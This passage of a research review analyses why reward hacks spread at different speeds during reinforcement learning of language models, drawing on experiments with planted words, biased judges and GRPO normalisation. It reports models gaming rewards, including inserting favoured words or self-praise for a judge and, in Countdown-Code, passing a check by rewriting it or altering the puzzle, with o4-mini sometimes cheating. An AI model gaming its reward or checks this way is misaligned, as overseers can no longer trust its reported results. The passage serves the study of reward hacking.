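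The figure of 3.7 for normalised advantages is also too low for real groups of answers. The calculation uses the standard deviation over all possible answers, which would give a success from a strategy used 1% of the time an advantage of about 9.9. In a group of 16, a single success has an advantage of about 3.9, as in the Qwen3-4B example, and no answer can have a larger one. With this limit, the strategy that starts at 1% takes five to six times as long as the one that starts at 10%.

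### When a second-best strategy gets in the way

With more than two strategies, a small difference at the start can have a much larger effect. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In one run, the best action starts at a probability of 5%, the second-best at 1% and the worst at 94%. After 100 iterations, the system almost always chooses the best action. The other run swaps the two small probabilities, so the best action starts at 1% and the second-best at 5%. The system then needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the second-best action.

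At the start of the slow run, both good actions earn far more than the average of about 0.15. But the second-best action is five times as likely to be chosen, so its score rises more than four times as fast. As that action becomes more likely, the average reward climbs towards 0.9, and the best action's lead over the average shrinks from 0.85 to about 0.1. The best action's probability falls for a while. Mei and colleagues used exact gradients in both runs, so unlucky sampling did not cause this.

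If the best action were honest work and the second-best a hack, someone observing the slow run might conclude that the hack was much easier to learn, and someone observing the fast run would conclude the opposite. Yet neither action is more complex than the other, because each is only a label with a reward attached.

Rad and colleagues found a related effect among equally good strategies. In their model of GRPO, if several kinds of answer all earn full reward, the one with the highest starting probability eventually takes all the probability. This result wrongly predicts that honest solving would beat the hack in the Qwen3-4B coding runs, since both earned the same reward and honest solving was far more common at the start.

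The likely reason is that Rad and colleagues' model describes a single prompt, while the coding runs used many. The initial success rate of about one fifth can be an average over problems the model being trained usually solves and problems it almost never solves. On the problems it almost never solves, the hack may have been the more common way to earn the reward, despite its low overall rate. The hack also works unchanged on every problem, so reinforcing it on one should make it more likely on the others. An honest solution probably transfers less. This difference in transfer leaves some room for intrinsic cost, because two lines of code can specify the hack for the whole dataset, and that kind of shortness helps it transfer. But showing how much this contributed would require measuring transfer.

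Huang, Xu and Li (2026) offer a way to make such a measurement in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define a strategy as a group of answers that training reinforces or suppresses together. To find these groups, they compute how a small update towards one answer changes the probability of another. On a set of maths problems, answers to the same problem strengthened one another much more when they used the same solution method. This supports treating a solution method as a single action, as the formulas do. Explaining the coding runs would require checking whether hacks strengthen one another across different problems more than honest solutions do.

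Solution styles can also overtake more common ones. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes language models pretrained on several maths datasets, each with its own answer style. In one experiment, reinforcement learning quickly moved the model to the style of the TinyGSM dataset, although that style was less frequent at the start. When the researchers doubled the amount of another dataset in pretraining, the starting mix of styles stayed similar, but reinforcement learning settled on that dataset's style instead, and accuracy fell. Starting frequency alone would have predicted the second result, in which the more common style prevailed, but not the first.

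### Whether a strategy is sampled at all

The formulas treat training as a smooth process in which a strategy used in 0.16% of answers receives 0.16% of the attention at every step. Real training works with a limited number of answers, and a rare strategy is usually absent from any particular group. If a group contains M answers, the chance that at least one of them uses a strategy with probability p is

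1 − (1 − p)^M

| Starting probability | Chance of appearing in a group of 16 | Chance of appearing in a group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |

The Qwen3-4B runs sampled 256 answers per step, so at a rate of 0.09%, hacks would at first have appeared about once every four steps. By chance, roughly one run in ten would contain no hack in its first ten steps. Hacking can therefore start to increase at different times in two runs with the same model, hack and reward, which is one reason for the variation between random seeds.

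When success is common, group size matters much less. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) trained three models with two group sizes and found that the average reward followed nearly the same curve for both. Larger groups made the updates less noisy but left the average update about the same. For a rare strategy, larger groups help mainly if they increase the total number of answers. Dividing 256 answers into four groups of 64 instead of 16 groups of 16 doesn't change how many are likely to contain the hack.

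How much a low starting probability slows learning also depends on whether one counts steps or answers. Heckel and colleagues point out that a model with success rate p needs about 1/p answers to produce one success, and they propose weighting the time spent at low success rates accordingly. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy that starts at 1% takes 2.1 times as many steps as one that starts at 10%, but about ten times as long with the proposed weighting.

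They also tested whether a different algorithm could reduce this delay. A three-billion-parameter model started out solving about 2.5% of arithmetic puzzles. It reached about 80% when trained with versions of the algorithm that gave extra weight to problems it rarely solved, compared with about 74% with GRPO. On two other maths datasets, where the models started at 30% to 40%, the algorithms performed about equally well. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered most when successes were rare, as they are at first for many hacks.

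### An experiment with planted words

Real hacks with different starting probabilities are hard to compare because they usually differ in other ways too. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from the AI company Prime Intellect, researchers avoided much of this problem by inventing a hack and changing only one word of it. They asked Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to write a story about an ancient forest. A hidden part of the reward depended on whether the story contained a particular word. The model had no hint of this, so it could find the hack only by using the word for some other reason and earning more reward.

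The researchers ran an experiment for each of six words, which they chose by trial and error to cover a wide range of starting frequencies. Each run lasted up to 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The third column below is based on the assumption that the batch size counts individual answers.

| Planted word | Share of answers before training | Expected number in a batch of 128 | Steps until half the answers contained it |
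|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

These hacks all have the same short description, "include this word", yet they take anywhere from zero to more than 100 steps to learn. If we assumed that models learn simple things first, we would wrongly conclude from the learning times alone that writing "Tuesday" is far more complicated than writing "forgotten".

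"Copper" took 4.1 times as long as "forgotten". For these two starting frequencies, the softmax gradient predicts a ratio of about 20, replicator dynamics about 2.3, and the softmax gradient with normalised advantages about 5.7. The normalised version is closest, but it doesn't fit the other words as well. "Midnight" took 1.6 times as long as "forgotten", close to the 1.7 predicted by replicator dynamics and well below the 2.5 predicted by the normalised gradient. "Tuesday" took at least 2.2 times as long as "copper", closest to the 2.0 predicted by the plain softmax gradient.

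Prime Intellect describes the relationship as log-linear above about 1%, with each doubling of the starting frequency saving three to five steps. Replicator dynamics produces this kind of pattern. Below 1%, the company says the relationship is flatter because an early search phase takes up most of the time. The search phase is plausible, since the three rarest words should appear less than once per batch at the start. But only "copper" and "ocean" fit a flatter curve. Going from "midnight" down to "ocean" added 26 steps, and going from "copper" down to "Tuesday" added more than 55.

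There is too little data to tell which formula is right. Prime Intellect does not report how it normalised advantages or how many answers were in each group, so there is no independent reason to expect one formula over another. The company also seems to have run each word only once. All six starting frequencies are multiples of 1/640, and if they came from 640 sampled stories, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. These counts are too small to rank the three words reliably. The main run cost $0.64 and took half an hour, so it would be cheap to repeat the experiment with many seeds and larger samples.

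The words also differ in more than frequency. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as in a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and training the model to use it hardly changed the rest of its vocabulary. Training it to use "Tuesday" changed the kind of story it told: the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, while words such as "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model used "Tuesday" less often at the start, but it may also have needed a larger change to use the word. Part of the difference in speed could therefore come from something closer to intrinsic cost, even in this simple experiment.

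### The same word at different speeds

In a second set of experiments, Prime Intellect always used "silver" as the planted word and changed how it scored the honest task. The model had to write short texts that met a list of requirements, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The prompts and the hidden reward were also the same in every run, so "silver" must have had the same starting probability each time.

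| How the writing task was scored | Score on the writing task | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check must pass | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

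The slowest run took twice as long as the fastest, even though the hack and its starting probability were the same. Random variation between runs could easily explain the gap between 47 and 51 steps, but probably not the gap between 38 and 77. According to Prime Intellect, the hack spreads fastest when the model can't improve its score on the honest task, because either the task is too hard or the score is already perfect. This fits the order of most of the rows, but it doesn't explain why the hack took longest with seven checks, where the honest score rose less than it did with the full list.

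Prime Intellect also added instructions at the start of the prompt. "Silver" took off at step 64 with no extra instruction, at step 41 when the instruction told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, and at step 51 when it allowed the model to optimise for any scoring pattern. With a three-billion-parameter model, the ban on metals again led to earlier hacking (step 53, against 66 with no instruction), but the model that was allowed to optimise for any scoring pattern did not hack within 100 steps.

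The company suggests that mentioning metals makes related words more likely, and that small models respond to the topic more reliably than to the word "not". If so, the ban sped up learning by raising the starting probability of "silver". A simple test would be to count how often the word appeared under each instruction before training. Even without that test, the result shows that changing the prompt can alter learning speed without altering the model or the hack.

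### Forecasting growth from frequency and advantage

A developer can use the same reasoning to predict which behaviours will spread. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes how it did this while training Beam, a language model with about 501 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning began, the team scored a few dozen groups of answers and measured two quantities for each behaviour of interest. One was π, the share of answers that showed the behaviour. The other was g, the number of standard deviations by which those answers outscored the alternatives in their group. The team then predicted the growth of the behaviour's log-odds L with the equation

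dL/dt ≈ 2κηg · π(1 − π)

where κη is a learning constant that they fitted on one completed run and used again for the others. If g is positive the behaviour should spread, if it is negative the behaviour should die out, and if it is close to zero the behaviour should stay at its starting frequency. The equation has no term for complexity.

In this equation, a larger advantage can make up for a lower frequency, and vice versa. A behaviour in 5% of answers needs an advantage about 3.4 times as large as one in 20% for its log-odds to grow equally fast at the start. Reflection calls the equation "replicator-type", but it matches the softmax gradient more closely, because rare behaviours gain log-odds more slowly. The equation differs from that gradient only in measuring the reward gap in standard deviations.

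In the two-strategy model, that gap would grow as the strategy became rarer, because nothing else made rewards differ. The Beam team instead measure it once at the start and treat it as fixed. This is reasonable for something like unnecessary formatting, since most of the variation in reward has other causes. It would be less accurate for a hack that is almost the only way to earn any reward.

The strongest quantitative results in this part of the report are about reward rather than behaviour. A companion equation predicts how much each component of the reward will rise, based on how much scores vary within a group. Across 318 training runs, its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts.

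The team report that the equation correctly predicted whether an unwanted behaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. They used such predictions to design filters and reward changes meant to reduce heavy use of templates and unnecessary formatting. These results are only weak evidence for the role of starting frequency, because the direction of change depends entirely on the sign of g and frequency affects only the speed.

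Another result from Beam shows that two models with the same average starting score can still learn at different speeds. The team rewrote some of the reasoning examples used in supervised fine-tuning to make them shorter and less formulaic. Before reinforcement learning, the new version of the model scored no better than the old one in conversation tests. To the team's surprise, it then improved much faster under an identical training recipe. One possible reason is that its answers varied more in quality, which would give training more to select from.

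### Strategies that never appear

In every formula in this section, a strategy that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Rad and colleagues describe this as a limit of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, since it can strengthen kinds of answer the model already produces but cannot create new ones. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect in a run of limited length. The Qwen3-4B runs sampled about 51,000 answers in 200 steps. A strategy that started at one in a million, and gained nothing from the reinforcement of related answers, would have had about a 5% chance of appearing at least once.

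When a hack fails to emerge in training, in many cases the model may never have tried it, so the failure alone doesn't show that the hack was too complicated. But complexity can also be why the model never tried it. If a strategy requires ten separate choices, and the model makes each of them correctly a quarter of the time, the full sequence appears in about one answer in a million. A high intrinsic cost can therefore slow learning by lowering the starting probability, much as a high running cost can slow it by lowering the reward. An experiment that makes two strategies equally common at the start would then remove part of the effect of complexity along with one strategy's head start.

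But simple strategies can also be rare. "Tuesday" and "whisper" are both single words, yet the Llama model used one about 500 times as often as the other in its forest stories.

The Beam team ran into this problem in practice when they wanted the model to admit that it did not know an answer. An admission takes one short sentence and earned half the reward of a correct answer, while a wrong answer earned nothing, but the model rarely made one. The team reasoned that reinforcement learning could not strengthen such a rare behaviour, so they first fine-tuned the model on examples in which about two thirds of the answers were admissions of ignorance. For reinforcement learning, they then left out questions on which all 16 sampled answers earned the same reward, because the model would have learned nothing from them.

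Training logs can help distinguish a strategy that was never tried from one that was tried and failed. If no answer in the log uses the strategy, its failure to spread is almost no evidence about its cost, and the next step is to fine-tune the model on a few examples of the strategy and train again. If hundreds of answers used it and received more reward than the others in their groups, but it still didn't spread, lack of exploration cannot be the reason.

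## Reward size and competition from the honest task

Once the model samples a strategy regularly, its growth depends on how much more reward it gets than the answers it competes with. With unnormalised gradients, doubling this gap halves the learning time, which makes a hack look twice as easy to learn. Training methods for language models often weaken this relation. Adam, for instance, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so doubling every reward in a run barely changes the steps it takes. GRPO has a similar effect within each group of answers because it divides by the standard deviation of their rewards.

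### When the size of a reward cancels

The size of an all-or-nothing reward cancels under GRPO, as the reward gap did in the two-strategy model. A success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of answers that succeed. If that share is a fifth, the advantage is 2, whether a success earns 1 point or 100. With only two answers per group, the size cancels for any kind of reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the advantages then depend only on the sign of the difference between the two rewards. An answer that scores 0.51 against 0.50 gets the same advantage as one that scores 1 against 0.

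The division can also magnify trivial differences. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), it gives every prompt the same total influence on the update, even those whose answers all score almost the same. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers when rewards were noisy and graded, but made little difference with all-or-nothing rewards for maths problems.

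Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Finishing a chore earned 10 points. At each step the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and it earned a small bonus if the prediction was better than the previous one. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus could account for most of the variation in reward, and the division used to compute advantages scaled that variation up to the usual size. Bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced similar-sized advantages, and in all three cases the agents completed at most 1% of chores by the end of training. When Wang removed only the division, the agents did about as well as agents trained without the bonus.

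This is a single-author preprint, but its algebra is easy to check. The algebra also shows that the weight matters again once the bonus and the other rewards contribute similar amounts of variation.

### A bonus on top of a noisy task reward

Many hacks earn something extra on top of an ordinary score. A judge might rate answers from 0 to 1 but also add a points for a flattering phrase. Let σ be the standard deviation of the ordinary score and p the share of answers with the phrase, and suppose the phrase is independent of the answer's quality. The variances then add, and the normalised gap between answers with and without the phrase is

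a / √(σ² + a²p(1 − p))

With σ = 0.3, this gives:

| Bonus a | Normalised gap when 1% of answers have the phrase | Normalised gap when 25% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 1.35 |
| 1.0 | 3.16 | 1.90 |

When a phrase appears in 25% of answers, raising its bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 (a factor of 3.3) raises the normalised gap by a factor of only about 2.1. At 1%, the gap rises almost in proportion to the bonus. But in a group of 16 answers, a phrase that appears at all is in at least a sixteenth of them, which lowers the increase for a rare phrase to a factor of about 2.7. The size of a bonus should therefore affect when a hack starts to spread quickly more than how fast it spreads once it is common.

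Independence between the rewards is a strong assumption. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that GRPO's denominator also contains the covariances between rewards, and that a reward on a large scale can dominate it. In its example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the total. If answers with the flattering phrase score 0.1 lower on the task itself, their net lead is 0.2 with the small bonus and 0.9 with the large one. The normalised gap then rises by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 2.1.

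The order in which rewards are added and normalised also matters. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that when two rewards were added together before normalisation, the one on the larger scale influenced the gradient about ten times as strongly, leaving the other with almost no effect. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately and then adding the results. Under that rule, the raw size of a bonus would have no effect, and only the weight the developer gives it would matter. The same model could therefore learn to exploit the same flaw in a judge faster under one training algorithm than under another.

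### How honest answers compete

Normalisation can remove the effect of reward size, but not the effect of competition from the honest task. Suppose a hack always succeeds, an honest attempt succeeds with probability s, and both earn R for a success. The gap in average reward is R(1 − s). While the hack is rare, the standard deviation is about R√(s(1 − s)), so the normalised gap is about √((1 − s)/s). This is 2 if honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and 0.5 if they succeed 80% of the time. The model should therefore initially learn the hack about four times as fast on the harder problems, whatever R is. Without normalisation the ratio is also four, because the gaps are 0.8R and 0.2R.

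This helps explain why Wu and Tang's models hacked sooner when fewer correct rollouts could contribute to an update. Competition from the honest task may also explain some of the variation in Prime Intellect's experiments, where the same planted word took from 38 to 77 steps to spread.

Honest methods compete with one another in the same way. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on number puzzles, long sums and difficult maths problems. They sorted the answers by method, mostly using another language model, and estimated each method's success rate by having the models finish partial answers that used it. Reinforcement learning shifted the models towards methods with higher success rates. In some cases, each method's success rate barely changed, so the improvement came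 mainly from choosing better among methods the model already had.

In their theory, training ends with each method's share proportional to

(starting share) × exp(success rate / β)

where β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 0.001, a typical value, a success rate one percentage point higher multiplies a method's relative share by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A method that starts a thousand times rarer than its rival can therefore still win, although the formula doesn't say when. Chen and colleagues prove that the best method takes over quickly if the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every other method. If the second-best method does better than that overall accuracy, their guarantee allows for a wait that grows faster than exponentially as the best method becomes rarer at the start.

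These results assume that each method's success rate stays constant during training. That is reasonable for a hack that works every time, but less reasonable for honest programming, because a model may get better at it.

### When partial success slows learning

In Mei and colleagues' example with three actions, learning also stalled for a long time on a second-best strategy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that such a delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. In one of their simulations, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and all the others earn −1. If the mediocre answer is more common at the start, the system concentrates on it and stalls. If the experimenter lowers the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the system moves directly to the best answer. A scoring error can therefore speed up learning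 of the intended behaviour.

One experiment tested this idea by using GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, on prompts with two formal requirements, such as starting the answer with a verb. One scoring rule gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing rule could lead it to learn both. When the starting frequencies were similar, the model tended to learn both under either rule. Someone who saw only the runs with partial credit might conclude that the neglected requirement was too complex for the model.

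In some cases with very unequal starting frequencies, the model quickly learned both requirements under partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing rule failed. Shang and colleagues conclude that how easily a model learns a requirement depends on more than its initial probability of meeting it. Other factors could include intrinsic cost, but also similarity between answers. In their theory, a mediocre answer delays learning more if reinforcing it makes the best answer less likely, and may cause no delay if it makes the best answer more likely.

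### The same reward for different starting models

The effect of a scoring rule depends on which answers the model gives, because a difference in reward between two answers has little influence if the model almost never produces one of them. A reward model is a network that scores answers in place of human judges. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training with a reward model is slow if its scores vary little across the answers the model being trained is likely to give, even if it ranks every pair of answers correctly.

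In experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, the initial variance of the scores correlated at 0.98 with the rise in training reward after one pass through the data. The researchers also squeezed a perfect scorer's scores closer together without changing their order. Answers improved more slowly under this scorer than under less accurate ones with more widely spread scores. All the scorers were on a common scale, so the difference came from how well each one separated the model's likely answers rather than from the units of the reward.

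Razin and colleagues also prove that no reward model is best for every starting language model. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each of two reward models rewards only one of them. A language model that almost never gives the first answer learns slowly from the reward model that favors that answer and quickly from the other, while the reverse is true for a language model that almost never gives the second. When they trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the reward model that led to the best answers varied by language model. One model may therefore learn a hack quickly and another learn it slowly, even if the hack would take the same number of bits to describe in both.

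In a related result, Shang's group prove that scoring errors hardly affect training over a given length of time if they occur only on answers that are rare enough at the start. But how rare the answers have to be depends exponentially on that length, so the result does not rule out a case like the Qwen3-4B coding runs, in which a hack rose from 0.09% to dominate.

### Rewards that change only the speed

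In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change learning speed without changing which policy, or way of choosing actions, is best. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, gives every state of an environment a number Φ, called its potential, and adds a bonus for each move from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. In a maze, the potential Φ could be minus the distance to the exit. With γ = 1, a step towards the exit earns 1 point and a step away loses 1. Walking in circles earns no net bonus, because the gains and losses cancel. Over a whole episode, the bonuses add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every episode starts at the same point and the final potential is fixed at zero, every route earns the same total bonus, so the bonuses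 don't change which route is best.

With reward shaping, the agent may learn the route to the exit much sooner, because it gets useful feedback before it first finds the exit. The route and any network that encodes it can be the same with and without shaping, so the difference in speed cannot come from the intrinsic cost of what the agent learns.

Such a bonus would do nothing in a run that gives each complete answer a single score, since every answer to a prompt would gain the same amount and the advantages would not change. It can help only when the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps. The prediction bonus in ALFWorld looks like this kind of shaping, but Wang explains that the theorem does not cover it because its potential depends on the agent's own predictions.

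### Eight runs with a biased judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a training environment with a known flaw in the judge. One language model scores each answer against a list of criteria, and a second checks for one particular feature. The reward is the first model's score, plus a bonus if the feature is present (0.5 in the main experiments).

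The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) and answering health questions (HealthBench). On each task they tried four biases, which favoured particular words, a blessing or friendly closing phrase, self-praise, or a rigid format. The model learned to hack in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were the closing phrase on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, and the team suggest these behaviours were too rare for the model to find in time.

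They date the onset of hacking by two signals. The average reward must exceed the average clean score, and the feature must be common among answers with a total reward of at least 0.99. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds, ranging from 0.08 to 0.12 points for the first signal and from 15% to 30% of those answers for the second, and took the most common result.

| Task | Bias | Onset (range across thresholds) | Odds ratio |
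|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Closing phrase | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

Hacking could lower performance on the honest task. After training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before any training.

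Wang and colleagues split the speed of hacking into discoverability (the time until hacking begins) and exploitability (how fast it grows afterwards). They link discoverability to an odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, that compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful answers. If 20% of the unsuccessful answers contained self-praise, for example, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 12% of the successful ones did. They explain the link by saying that training on the honest task also reinforces features that tend to accompany good answers.

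Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. A correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time with so few runs. Reward may also explain the link. If a feature tends to appear in worse answers, those answers lose task points, so they outscore the others by less than the bonus. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is, although the team cites rarity to explain the two settings without hacking.

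The paper's figures don't support its claim that hacking still started earlier when the odds ratio was higher after the bonus was changed to 0.3 or 1.0. With a bonus of 0.3, the odds ratio was higher for the format on VerInstruct (0.88) than for particular words on HealthBench (0.79), but hacking started later with the format, at step 316 compared with step 133 for the words. The same mismatch appears with a bonus of 1.0.

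### Whether slow growth means a difficult strategy

In every run except the one with the format on VerInstruct, five of the six, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. To find out why the format differed, the team asked the untrained model to produce each feature. It succeeded 100% of the time with particular words, 98.7% with the closing phrase and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the format. The team concludes that growth after onset depends on how hard a feature is to generate, and elsewhere calls this difficulty the bias's "intrinsic complexity".

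The conclusion rests largely on one slow run with one model. The team did not vary difficulty alone, so the format may have grown slowly for other reasons, such as a conflict with the formatting instructions in the VerInstruct prompts. Success when prompted is also an imperfect measure of a format's complexity, since a model can fail at a simple format that was rare in its pretraining text.

The difference in success is also too small to explain the difference in speed through reward alone. If attempts at the format succeed 66% of the time, the average bonus per attempt falls by a third, which should slow growth by a factor of about 1.5 without normalisation. The format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, while particular words on HealthBench took 18 steps to go from 20% to 60%. In log-odds per step, the words grew about 26 times as fast. Difficulty might also slow learning in some other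 way, but the prompting test does not show how.

The paper's strongest argument comes from changing the size of the bonus. If reward determined the growth rate, a larger bonus should have produced faster growth.

| Setting | Bonus | Onset | Step at which use reached 20% | Further growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words, HealthBench | 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 29 steps to 60% |
| | 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 18 steps to 60% |
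| | 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 20 steps to 60% |
| Rigid format, VerInstruct | 0.3 | 316 | 171 | 140 steps to 30% |
| | 0.5 | 301 | 171 | 140 steps to 30% |
| | 1.0 | 262 | 169 | 143 steps to 30% |

The format grew at almost the same rate with every bonus. But most of this growth happened before the onset of hacking, so the similar rates are weak evidence about growth afterwards. With a bonus of 0.5, for instance, the format rose from 20% to 30% between steps 171 and 311, and the onset was at step 301.

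The onset depends on the bonus partly by definition, because an average excess of 0.10 points requires a third of the answers to earn the bonus when it is 0.3, but only a tenth when it is 1.0. This could explain why the format's onset moved from step 316 to step 262 even though its frequency followed nearly the same course. Particular words did reach a frequency of 20% much sooner with a larger bonus, so the bonus seems to have had a real effect in that setting.

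### What normalisation could explain

GRPO's normalisation may have hidden much of the effect of bonus size. In the worked example with a task-reward standard deviation of 0.3, a bonus of 1.0 should produce growth about twice as fast as a bonus of 0.3, rather than 3.3 times as fast. For particular words, growth was about 1.5 times as fast with the larger bonus (20 steps instead of 29). With so few runs, both this result and the larger effect of the bonus on the time to reach 20% are compatible with that explanation.

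Normalisation is a much less convincing explanation for the format. The division would keep the difference in speed within 2% only if the clean scores within a group had a standard deviation below about 0.03, a tenth of the value in the example. The calculation also assumes that the format is unrelated to answer quality, but the format's odds ratios of 0.86 to 0.95 suggest a slight negative relation, which would make the size of the bonus matter more.

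The three format runs also reached 20% within two steps of one another and 30% within one step, although separate training runs usually differ by far more. Perhaps responses in the format earned higher clean scores even without the bonus, and the runs shared a random seed and prompt order. The bonus would then have had little to do with the early rise. Wang's group also trained a model on VerInstruct without a bonus, so they could test this by counting how often that model used the format. To test the role of normalisation, they could repeat the runs with all three bonuses without dividing by the standard deviation.

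## Strategies already present in pretraining text

Qwen3-4B could already praise its own answers on request before any reinforcement learning in the CHERRL experiments. It presumably learned this from pretraining text, so reinforcement learning only had to make the behavior more frequent. A model can therefore seem to learn a strategy quickly when it had already learned it in pretraining.

### Better scores from meaningless rewards

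This is easiest to see when the reward cannot teach the model anything about the task. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes training language models on maths problems while rewarding answers at random or rewarding wrong answers. Qwen2.5 base models, which had no instruction training, still became more accurate on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, while a Llama model's accuracy eventually fell. The paper attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that Qwen's pretraining data contained the test problems.

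Some of the apparent gain may also come from the prompt format. The official chat template, fixed text that marks who is speaking, sharply lowered the Qwen base models' accuracy because they had not trained with it. A learning curve that starts from this lowered score overstates what the model learns.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Rewarding incorrect answers greatly improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B remained low. The researchers also gave models the beginning of a problem and measured how well they completed the text. Training improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completions, which suggests that it made memorised text easier to retrieve. Qwen3-8B's completions improved less, so memorised text may not explain all of its gain in accuracy.

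In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model also benefited from meaningless rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle, but not on the other tasks. The effect therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and task.

### Frequency and ready-made components

Pretraining text can raise a strategy's starting probability, so the strategy starts to spread sooner, as happened with the planted words. It can also give the network ready-made components for the strategy, so that each update changes behaviour more.

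A small calculation shows how much components could matter. Suppose a strategy's log-odds rise by s when one particular weight rises by one unit. A plain gradient step changes that weight in proportion to s, so the log-odds rise per step in proportion to s². If two strategies start at 1% probability and earn the same reward, but s is twice as large for one, that strategy reaches 50% in a quarter of the steps. With Adam, which evens out the step sizes, it would take about half the steps.

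A large s means that the network already contains most of what the strategy needs, so changing the weight turns the strategy on. A small s means that the same change does little, because the parts are missing or poorly connected. The two strategies would look identical before training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* makes the general point that a hidden capability and an absent one can produce the same initial scores. If a model already has eight rules it might apply, and an example fits only one of them, that example is enough to identify which rule to use. A model without the rule has to build it from many examples.

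In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show how small the necessary change can be. They used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion parameters. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Twenty-six bytes is far too little to contain a method for solving these problems, so the method must have been in the model already. The 91% is a final score rather than a gain, and the experiment measures the size of the change rather than the number of training steps.

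*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning mostly changes a small set of critical tokens in an answer, and that these changes bring out patterns of reasoning the base model already had. This may be why a model learns a strategy faster when the strategy already appeared in its pretraining text.

### About 190 cheating examples

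*Countdown-Code* tests how much effect a few examples can have. The task is the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives two Python files, one with the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the solution, and the other with a function that checks the solution. The model has to return both files, so it can pass the check by solving the puzzle, by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the check. Apart from a small formatting component, the reward depends only on whether the check passes. The researchers separately calculate whether the answer solves the original puzzle, but do not use the result in training.

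The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight Qwen and Llama models. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini before repeating the reinforcement learning. They had kept only answers that passed the check, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of these (roughly 190) passed because o4-mini had cheated, which it sometimes did when it could not find a solution.

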